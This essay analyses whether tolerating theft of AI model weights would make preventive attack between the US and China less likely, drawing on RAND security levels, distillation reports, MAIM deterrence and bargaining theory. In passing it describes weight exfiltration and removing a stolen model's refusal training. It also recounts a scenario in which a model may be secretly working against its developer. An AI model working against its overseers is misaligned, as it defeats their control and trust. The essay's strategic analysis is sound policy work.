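# Would tolerating the theft of AI model weights make preemptive attack less likely?

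## Theft, sabotage and attack: the question and its terms

A handful of companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and their closest rivals are in China. Both governments see the technology as a source of military and economic power, so the gap between the two countries is a matter of national security. The trailing state can try to close the gap through its own research, but it can also steal the leader's models, sabotage the leader's projects or attack them openly.

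Security strong enough to stop the theft may increase the risk of an attack, even though it seems clearly good for the leading state, if a rival that can no longer steal the weights concludes that only violent options remain. The size of that added risk depends first on what a thief would gain.

### What a stolen model is worth

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer produces the weights by training the model, using thousands of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust each number until the model's answers improve. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without training it. Between states, weight theft means that someone working for a government, inside or outside the developer, secretly copies the file.

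RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains that this file is the thing to steal because it holds the result of everything expensive about making the model: the chips, the data and the improvements in method that went into the training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for every 750 words or so. A thief would also need chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Training costs have risen since. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, the policy researcher Miles Brundage expected that a single training run would before long cost more than Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack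 on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars. At that level, even a very elaborate theft would cost much less than training the model.

A thief can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights.

Other ways of exploiting a rival's model yield less than stealing its weights. One is distillation, which means training one's own model on another model's outputs. This copies some of the other model's abilities but not its weights. Some observers suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of building its R1 model partly in this way. Brundage had seen no conclusive proof, and noted that R1 in any case fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. Another way is to use a model without authorisation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133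 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and ran models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They took no weights, and Anthropic closed the route within a day of learning of it, whereas a developer cannot cut off a thief who has a copy of the weights.

A state that steals a model's weights still needs chips, which limit how many copies it can run and whether it can train a successor. It also needs know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes this as scattered across code, documents, conversations and the heads of staff; the weights reveal only some of it. The theft also doesn't give the state the leader's next model, and methods improve quickly. According to the same report,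 better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state that was a year behind would draw level when it stole the model, but would soon start to fall behind again unless it could build on what it took or steal again.

### How well developers guard the weights

RAND's 2024 report also supplied the scale that most people now use to discuss protection. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system could probably hold off. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers professionals making low-effort, opportunistic attempts, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. A system at SL4 could withstand most of the standard operations that leading intelligence agencies run, which the top states can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is meant for the few operations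 to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim such a system would defeat most of them.

In mid-2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Among other things, it would require keeping the weights behind eight independent layers of security, and on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that firms cannot reach SL5 alone, because only a government can provide secure isolated sites and counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators, and because the firm pays for each extra layer while society gets most of the benefit. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's best operation. If the second group is right, the leading state has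 less choice about whether to tolerate theft than people debating the question assume.

Developers do not publish their level, so outsiders estimate it. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, put most frontier laboratories in May 2025 at the end of SL2 and the start of SL3, with a few beginning on SL4. That month Anthropic described its own new security measures as protection against non-state attackers, which is roughly what SL3 means. The most recent public estimate, from the spring 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, is that frontier companies are "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with some individual SL4 measures in place. This is one analyst's judgement, with no stated method, but it fits the two earlier accounts, and all three describe security well below SL5. Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is only a little above current practice, at SL4, according to *Anthropic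 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi's commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy.

Tolerating theft, in the sense of not building the security that would stop a top state attacker, is therefore already the status quo, and nobody had to choose it. According to Brundage, companies secure the weights as much as they think they can while racing one another, because every restriction on who can access the weights slows research. The open questions are whether the leading state should pay for the missing security, and how its rival would respond if it did.

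### The trailing state's options

The rival's options can be ranked from least to most violent. The least violent is for the trailing state to catch up by its own work. The time that would take is the usual measure of the leader's lead, and it may be short. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had models attack a simulated corporate network and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse, scoring below a model seven months older that was already behind the frontier for cyber tasks. Those results cover one kind of skill and only models that companies have chosen to release, so the gap between the best unreleased systems could be wider.

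Theft is the next step in escalation, followed by sabotage, which means damaging the rival's project by cyber, covert or physical means, short of open war. Thiergart describes tampering so hard to detect that a project merely underperforms and wastes resources for a while. The most severe step is open attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the race towards superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks), considers limited strikes on data centres and chip factories with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons.

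Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a copy and leaves the victim's model intact, while sabotage and attack set the victim back without giving the attacker a model. Either approach could satisfy a state that only wants to avoid being left behind, which is why some think one might replace the other. But a copy of today's model does little for a state that wants to stop its rival from ever building a particular AI system. Theft can also aid sabotage because, as Thiergart warns, stolen technical secrets make it better informed. A spy inside a laboratory may therefore be either the first step of an attack or a substitute for one, and the victim may not be able to tell which, or whose spy it is.

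Strategists distinguish two motives for attacking first. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, to keep Iraq from eventually building a nuclear weapon. A preemptive attack, in the strict sense, is meant to stop an attack that the rival seems about to launch. The usual example is June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked.

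Writers on AI blur preemptive and preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman call a strike on American AI infrastructure "preemptive" because it would come before superintelligence exists, but in the older vocabulary that makes it preventive. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A copy of the leader's model may reassure a state that fears falling behind, but it will do little to reassure one that expects an imminent attack. In the argument over theft, the trailing state's motive is mostly preventive, and preemption becomes a motive once either side starts to expect the other to strike.

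### The fear of a decisive advantage

States do not normally bomb one another over a lead in software, so the argument depends on a larger fear, that a rival will gain what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. This is superiority so great that other states, even nuclear-armed ones, could not resist its holder. Katzke and Futerman, who call it a "decisive military advantage", set two conditions for it. AI would have to produce a very rapid or sudden leap in military power, because if the gains were gradual, other states could run their own projects and keep up. It would also have to break nuclear deterrence, so that a country with a large arsenal could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

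*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence: sensors and analysis that expose missile submarines, AI that locates every mobile launcher, and effective missile defence. The paper calls this outcome a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from a lesser dominance, in which one state can subdue others by conventional or cyber means but every state's nuclear deterrent survives. All of this is conjecture about systems that do not exist. But the theft question depends more on what governments believe than on whether they are right, because a government that thinks its rival is a year from such a monopoly has a motive to act within the year.

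Hendrycks and colleagues built a proposal on that motive, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project first, through anything from covert interference in training runs to physical strikes on data centres, so no state makes the bid. They hold that sabotage is easy enough that the AI powers are already in this position and now need to keep it stable. To do that, they want states to specify in advance how they would respond to each provocation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

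Most of the debate about theft and attack now takes place within the MAIM framework. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues call for protecting model weights from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Between great powers, they consider espionage useful because it lets a state detect a dangerous project in time to deter it. Watching a rival's project is different from stealing its model, but both depend on getting inside the laboratory, so security that prevents theft will probably prevent observation too.

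### The dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that America's adversaries may keep pace with an American project to build superintelligence by stealing from it, but that the project may provoke military intervention if espionage is not possible. The second claim follows from their assumption that each state puts its own survival first and understands what superintelligence would mean. Such a state would not seek a full nuclear exchange, which is as bad as the outcome it fears. It might still risk a limited attack, in the hope that it would stay limited, if the alternative were to live permanently under a rival's power. They add that extreme security tends to concentrate a project in one place, where a single strike could destroy it.

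Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons adversaries might not attack the project, and trust none of them. The adversaries might not have grasped what is at stake, but then there would be no race to justify the project. The project might stay secret, but its size and energy use make that unlikely. Or the adversaries might think their own chances of winning are good enough that an attack is not worth the risk. Stealing model weights is one way a trailing state could get close enough to believe this. Katzke and Futerman do not welcome that outcome, because a race that close would leave no spare time for safety, and advocates of an early American lead want the lead in order to have that time.

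They also do not recommend lax security. They use the dilemma to argue against racing at all, and they want the United States and China to hold back together, each able to verify that the other is doing so. Their passage supports tolerating theft only if stolen weights really would keep the trailing state close, and if a state kept close would then leave the leader's data centres alone. They use "may" in both halves of the dilemma, and much depends on how likely each one is.

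Those who accept both steps answer that tolerating theft makes attack less likely, because a trailing state with a copy of the leader's model has less reason to fear being left defenceless. In their view, a state without a copy could stop the leader from pulling ahead only through sabotage or attack.

The opposing answer is that theft shifts the risk of attack from the lagging state to the leading one, which gains a reason to strike before it loses its lead. Theft also speeds up the race, since the thief gets a faster start on the next model and the victim has to hurry to stay ahead.

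## The case that theft calms the trailing state

### Why states attack early

People who think theft could calm a rival rely on a standard account in political science of why a state would start a war before anyone threatens it. War destroys lives and wealth, so for almost any dispute there is some bargain both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach that bargain. One of his answers is that neither side can rely on the other to keep it.

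Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than another. It would gladly promise not to exploit its new strength to head off an attack, but no court or police force could hold it to that promise. The other state can foresee that its rival will be able to demand more once it is stronger, so it may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can arise even between governments that understand each other perfectly and would both rather avoid war. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival has outgrown it.

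In the AI case, the leading state is the rising one, because its models may soon give it much more power. The trailing state is in relative decline, even if its own AI improves every month.

Robert Powell (2006) worked out how large the expected shift has to be. Let p be the leading state's chance of winning a war today, Δ the amount by which AI will raise that chance, and d the share of everything at stake that a war would destroy. A trailing state that fights now can expect to end up with (1 − p)(1 − d) of the stakes. If it waits, the leading state can insist on (p + Δ)(1 − d), since it could expect that much from a later war, and the trailing state keeps the remainder. For a state that cares mainly about the long run, fighting now is better when

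Δ(1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, for example, the trailing state is better off fighting when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

The leader's present chance of winning, p, drops out of the condition, so in this model a state's motive to attack depends on how much further it expects to fall behind, not on how far behind it is today. Because Δ cannot exceed 1, no shift is large enough to justify a war that destroys half the stakes or more. An all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so the model gives a state a motive only for attacks it expects to stay limited, which are the kind Katzke and Futerman worry about.

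The shift must also be fast. In Powell's general version, bargaining breaks down when the change in power from one round to the next is bigger than the total the two sides save by staying at peace. If the same change takes many rounds, the rising state can offer enough at each step to make waiting worthwhile.

Fearon illustrates the motive with 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia had no way to bind itself to a milder policy in the Balkans once it had grown. He doubts that this fear alone produced the war, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear made Berlin more willing to risk war. Fear of a rival's AI could likewise make a government reckless in a crisis over something else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think an AI race would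 make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to escalate into war.

Superintelligence would make the commitment problem unusually severe, according to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. States keep treaties partly because other states would punish them for breaking them, for instance by cutting trade or military cooperation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the punishment, and the essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. If that country could somehow guarantee that it would leave the others alone and share the wealth, they would have little reason to risk a war.

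Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, pointed out that this account of preventive war does not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem. Bombing data centres would destroy chips but leave the knowledge of how to build the next model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that such threats and attacks could slow AI for a while but not halt it, because methods and hardware would keep improving. A trailing state that expected to face the same rival again in two years would have less reason to strike than Powell's condition implies.

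### What theft would change

Theft would reduce Δ. If the trailing state expects to have a copy of each important model soon after the leader does, it expects the leader's chance of winning a war to rise by less, and waiting becomes safer. In the example above, the trailing state would find fighting worthwhile if it expected a rise of 40 points, but not if it expected 15. The leader can still grow stronger, as long as theft slows the divergence enough that the two sides can keep bargaining.

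Fearon considered this solution, though he was writing about armies and territory. He wrote that the problem may ease "if the determinants of military power can reliably be transferred between states". A rising state might even want to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He interprets an old European custom this way. When one power gained territory, the others expected it to let them make compensating gains, and sometimes it did. Stolen weights would also compensate the trailing state, but without the leader's consent.

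Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applies the idea to AI in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Delaney thinks supremacy would depend on the gap in capabilities, so the United States would not gain it just by reaching superintelligence a week before China. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, a small lead could quickly grow into a large one. But if the trailing state can still steal weights well into that process, a large lead may never appear. The trailing state would then have no decisive advantage to fear and no need to attack.

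He offers this as one reason among several why China might hold back, in an essay that collects the strongest arguments on each side and does not endorse them all. The essay breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and gives a probability for each:

| Claim | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will attack or sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
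| If so, the US will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives Delaney roughly a 25% chance that these dynamics slow AI development by six months or more. The first two alone come to about 42%, his implied chance that China both fears for its future and acts on that fear. Much of that 42% comes from milder actions. His list runs from cyberattacks on training runs through hired saboteurs and assassinations to missiles and nuclear detonations in the upper atmosphere, and he thinks each is much less likely than the milder ones before it. So if theft calmed China, it would prevent many more cyberattacks than missile strikes. Delaney also doesn't estimate how far his 60% for the second claim would fall if stealing weights stayed easy, so his figures don't measure how much theft would reduce the danger.

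Rendall and his co-authors are more doubtful that the danger of preemptive attack is large. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They accept that this could change if one side's leading AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. If they are right, the risk of attack is small until late in the race, so theft can do little to reduce it before then.

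Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state may need to be many steps ahead before its AI lets it dominate others, since a single improvement may not be decisive. They argue that such a lead is unlikely under current security, because competitors may always catch up by stealing the weights if they have the skill to use and improve the model. The AI systems might even provide some of that skill. Rendall and his co-authors also mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, citing Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper and an interview with the policy researcher Helen Toner. Two of them wrote that earlier paper, so citing it adds little independent support.

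### Whether anyone recommends it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the point to argue against racing, since it shows that winning the race is worth less than it seems. They do not recommend leaving weights exposed.

Other writers only raise the possibility. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that easy theft makes losing the race less bad, because the winner does not keep sole possession of advanced AI for long. The post is mainly about the incentive to race and does not call weight security harmful on balance. In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, on the same forum, Jordan wrote that securing AI laboratories "could actually make things worse". He compared a world where anyone could steal any model, so that nobody would gain much by training one, with a world where nobody could steal models and whoever first built AI as able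 as humans could dominate everyone else. He presented this as a puzzle that confused him.

Some people accept theft for reasons that do not depend on whether it affects the risk of war. These people, whom Brundage calls "security doomers", believe that no defence would stop a capable state, or that building one would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage disagrees and thinks the weights are worth protecting even where other security measures are not worth the delay.

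Delaney comes closest to a recommendation. For readers who would rather live with MAIM than with an American race to superintelligence, his advice includes not pursuing SL5. He argues that weaker security lets states see more of what happens inside each other's projects. It also makes cyberattacks on those projects more effective, so a state that wanted to stop one would be less likely to resort to missiles. He does not cite theft as a reason. He gives nearly opposite advice to readers who prefer the race, including hardening data centres in advance and threatening severe retaliation.

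Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share the worry behind this advice. If AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, they write, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training an advanced model there. This case for imperfect security accepts more cyberattacks on the leader in return for fewer missile strikes, and it would hold even if no model were copied. The argument from theft instead expects a rival with a good enough copy to leave the leader alone.

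So none of these writers recommends tolerating theft to keep the peace, and the argument has to be judged on its reasoning. Three facts about the present rivalry weaken that reasoning: China is short of chips, it cannot know whether the next theft will succeed, and it already copies American models in other ways.

### A thief with few chips

Delaney himself raises the first doubt about his version of the argument, which is that China may lack the computing power to compete even with the same models. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes advice and interviews on AI risk, put American AI computing power in 2026 at roughly 16 times China's, and American production of new capacity at about 50 times China's. It compiled these rounded figures from other people's research.

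If both countries used the same share of their chips to run a stolen model, the United States could run about 16 copies for every Chinese one. Running fewer copies is a commercial handicap for a country that sells the model as a product. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts for this reason that a thief such as Russia could match OpenAI's prices. The handicap becomes strategic if the copies do research, because the leader would have about 16 times as many automated researchers working on the next model and far more chips to train it on. The gap would therefore begin to reopen on the day of the theft.

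The present gap suggests how far a thief might fall behind between thefts. Across dozens of tests, according to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, which is close to what AISI found for cyber skills. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind. A thief that caught up and then relied only on its own chips would presumably drift back towards that figure. If it stole a new model every six months and made no progress in between, its model would be six months old just before each theft, hardly an improvement on where China is now.

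The best reply is that the trailing state only needs to avoid becoming helpless, which for a nuclear power may take much less than parity. Delaney points out that a state can keep its nuclear command systems physically cut off from other networks, and that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon before someone noticed. Dozens of warheads might survive. A stolen model could help the trailing state find and repair weak points in those systems, which takes far fewer copies than serving hundreds of millions of customers. American firms have also committed much of their computing power to customers, and Amazon does not expect to have enough to meet demand this year or next. Washington could redirect those chips in an emergency, but it would have to decide to, and other governments would probably notice.

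This reply is stronger if the danger comes from what a model can do than if it comes from how many copies are running. If a model could discover a flaw in a missile warning network, for example, one good stolen copy may be enough to discover the same flaw and fix it. But if the danger is a vast automated workforce designing weapons and running the factories that make them, a thief with a sixteenth of the chips would fall behind even with identical weights. The number of copies would matter most in Delaney's scenario, where theft continues deep into an intelligence explosion, so the shortage of chips weakens his argument most in the case he made it for.

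Washington also has some control over the shortage. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in foreign data centres, above all in Malaysia and Singapore. Rented chips may be of little use for a stolen model, since running it on them would risk exposing the theft. If a leading state closed these routes but left its weights exposed, its rival would still get the models but could do less with them.

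### Counting on the next theft

Whether a trailing state attacks preventively depends on what it expects to happen if it waits, including whether it will be able to steal the next model and the one after that. Fearon's solution requires reliable transfers of power, but one successful theft shows only that the weights could be stolen at that time. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row is about 41%.

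The leader also cannot promise to keep its weights easy to steal. No government could say so openly, and its reason to secure the weights would be strongest when the models were most valuable. The commitment problem that theft was supposed to ease therefore returns as doubt about whether the thefts can continue. If the trailing state learned that its rival was moving to SL5, it would expect a large, sudden shift in power and might strike in the months before the new defences were ready.

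One failed theft need not alarm the trailing state while AI improves gradually, because it can try to steal the next model. According to the LessWrong essay, a state with a few spies inside its rival's leading project would probably also have decent knowledge of the rival's capabilities and plans. The essay treats uncertainty about these things as a cause of war, because two sides that disagree about their relative strength find it harder to settle. On this view, a state confident that its spies would give it enough warning of a dangerous leap can put off the decision to attack, even if it is unsure of stealing every future model. It could probably still attack later, because AI computing is concentrated in large sites that Delaney regards as fairly easy to sabotage or destroy.

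That is an easier condition to meet, but it has weaknesses. The LessWrong essay concedes that better knowledge of a rival's AI might alarm a government instead of reassuring it. Delaney thinks China would have time to react to an intelligence explosion lasting months to years, but that a sudden breakthrough in method could catch it unawares. He would find such a breakthrough surprising after years of fairly steady progress. Tighter security could also deprive the trailing state of its copies and its warning at the same time. Theft can make it reasonable for the trailing state to wait for a while, but it cannot offer the lasting security that a binding promise would.

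### What theft adds to distillation

Stolen weights matter less to a state that can stay close without them, and China already does so, partly through distillation. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the American cyber defence agency CISA described the practice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had drawn billions of tokens (short fragments of text) out of American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", bought subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. They collected the models'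 answers and, where they could, their step-by-step reasoning.

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, a stronger claim than Brundage was willing to make about DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. One detail the agencies give in support looks wrong. Their list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and its companion V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but they do not say so.

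Other evidence supports the general picture. 80,000 Hours reports that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, the same effect as quadrupling China's chips. This would account for most of the difference between the 13-month lag expected from China's computing power and the six-and-a-half-month lag measured in tests.

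China's own research also helps narrow the gap. DeepSeek became known for getting more out of fewer chips, and more than half of the world's leading AI researchers took their first degrees in China, where a growing number now stay to work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also report an argument that extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, which makes it easier to catch up with the frontier than to push it forward. These factors leave a gap of at most about six and a half months for theft to close. Beijing apparently finds a gap of that size tolerable, perhaps because it is small or because China's leaders do not yet believe a decisive advantage is near. If the second explanation is right, their calm today is weak evidence of how they would react to the same gap later.

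But distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query, so a company can prevent it by keeping the model internal. The agencies say Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3, which was possible because Fable 5 was available to customers. The LessWrong essay predicts that developers will start keeping their most advanced models internal for longer. In an intelligence explosion, the most important models might be used only inside the laboratory, to build their successors. The trailing state could not then distil those models and would have to steal their weights to get a copy.

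Theft may therefore do little to reassure the trailing state today but a great deal later, when the leader no longer releases its best models to the public. If the leader tightened security now, China would lose little, since distillation would continue. If the leader tightened security and withdrew its best models from customers at the same time, it would cut off both theft and distillation. The trailing state would then have the most reason to expect a large and rapid shift in power.

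## The case that theft provokes the leading state

Even if theft calms the trailing state, the leading state still has to decide how to respond, and it is the stronger of the two. Opponents of tolerating theft argue that being robbed gives the leading state a new reason to attack.

### What the leader loses

When a government discovers a theft, its lead has already shrunk, because its rival now has a model that the government's own developers spent heavily to train. The theft also shows that the government's defences have failed. The rival can probably take the next model too, so the government can no longer count on rebuilding its lead.

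Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for guarding weights on these grounds in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China, but he feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just as such models were about to speed up their own improvement. Even if China had been far behind, it could immediately use copies to work on superintelligence, and the American lead would vanish. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months at that stage could be militarily decisive.

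Aschenbrenner argues that even if the United States stayed just ahead after a theft by working faster, as some people expect, a lead of one or two months would be a poor substitute for one or two years. The longer lead would leave time to make the systems safe and to manage the upheaval they cause. He also doubts that the United States would stay ahead, because China may be able to build giant data centres faster. If so, equal models might be enough for China to win.

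He also explains why one theft makes others likely. Stopping a top state attacker would require new hardware and differently designed data centres, which he expects to take years. A leader that had not started this work early could keep developing models while its rival copied each new one, or pause development until its defences were ready and perhaps lose its lead through the delay.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States would have to race if China stole its model weights. He does not predict American strikes on Chinese data centres in his case for security. The argument that the United States might strike comes from applying Fearon's commitment problem to the leading state. Once China has the weights, it cannot credibly promise not to use them, because nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy. The United States would then be in relative decline, and it might prefer to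 strike while China is still working out how to run the model. Its targets would be the data centres where China would run the copy and train a successor.

In Powell's model, a state fights when it expects to be weaker later than it is today. A theft that only stops the leader from pulling further ahead doesn't change the current balance of power, so it gives the leader no reason to fight. The leader has a preventive motive only if its better AI already makes it stronger in war and the copy will soon take that advantage away. By this reasoning, a government has much more reason to fight over the theft of a model that is already designing its weapons than over the theft of a commercial chatbot.

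Governments may not reason so carefully, and one that has planned on future supremacy may treat losing that prospect as a defeat. The theory of offensive realism holds that great powers seek as much power as they can get. Delaney considers the possibility that the United States behaves this way, in which case it might accept a greater risk of war for the chance of a decisive advantage.

Leads also shrink without theft. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But theft is sudden, and it is something the rival does to the leader. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, apparently by one of the MAIM paper's authors, describes weight theft as arguably "a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between states.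 A leader that took this view would see its own strike as retaliation.

MAIM's supporters expect the United States to make threats as well as receive them. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt argue that Washington should warn rivals against destabilising AI projects. A Chinese project that used stolen weights to catch up could well count as one.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

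*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a theft might play out, in a month-by-month scenario about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

In the scenario, Chinese intelligence thinks in 2026 that it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's research into better methods. The thieves use an insider's access to copy the file in under two hours, taking about 4% of it from each of some 25 servers. A monitoring system detects the traffic, and the White House concludes that a state was responsible.

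The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already gathered 40% of its AI computing power at a single hardened site with no outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. In August, when AI systems are doing most of OpenBrain's research, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as "a final option".

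In October, OpenBrain's safety researchers warn that its newest model may be working against the company. Slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem "extreme and unlikely" to those involved. In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, OpenBrain races on. China offers unprecedented concessions in November, nine months after the theft, in exchange for an agreed pause. The President refuses because the United States is winning, and he has still not ordered a strike.

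The scenario therefore supports only part of the provocation argument. The theft leads to retaliation and raises tension, but the strikes are planned in case the lead is threatened, and the lead survives. DeepCent runs and improves Agent-2, but by August it is progressing half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has 10% of the world's AI computing power while OpenBrain has 20%.

The theft does not calm China either. In August its leaders discuss emergency plans more urgently than the Americans do. Some want to try another theft, perhaps by getting inside a data centre, while others want action against Taiwan, whose factories make most American AI chips. After a single theft, the United States is preparing to defend its lead by force, and China is considering force because it is still behind.

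The scenario illustrates how a theft could have these effects, but it isn't evidence that a real one would, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose how each event leads to the next. They chose with some care, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but players in an exercise don't risk a real nuclear war. The writers present the story as one of many possible futures and warn that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026. The theft and everything that follows it take place in 2027.

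### When neither side is safely ahead

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent never catches up. If theft did bring the rivals level, as proponents of tolerating it hope, both might have reason to strike. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it right away, and whoever is on track to come second has a strong incentive to "flip the gameboard" before that happens. If neither state is clearly ahead, neither knows which position it will be in, so each has to plan for both.

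The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of danger the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may think the same of him.

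Between two AI powers, fear of attack would build up in steps. Each state thinks the other could reach a decisive advantage within months, which gives each some preventive motive to attack the other's project. Each then realises that its rival has the same motive and may attack first. Being hit first is worse than hitting first, because the victim loses its chips while the attacker still has its own. A state that would otherwise have waited now has a preemptive motive too. Its rival can foresee this and becomes more likely to attack to protect itself, which gives the first state still more to fear.

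Some invented numbers show how little hostility this requires. Suppose a state loses 1 unit if it strikes first, whatever its rival does, 4 units if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. It should then strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 25%. It believes there is a 10% chance that the rival government is set on attacking, which is too low to justify a strike. But it also believes there is an 18% chance that the rival is merely nervous, and would strike if it saw even a 10% risk of being attacked. Together these make a 28% chance of attack, so the first state should strike, even though it doesn't want war and its rival would most likely have left it alone.

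RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr foresaw something like this if states adopted MAIM. In their commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, they warned that each side would examine the other's progress with an intensity "verging on paranoia", a warning Mazarr repeats in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They thought this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because neither side would know when the critical moment had arrived.

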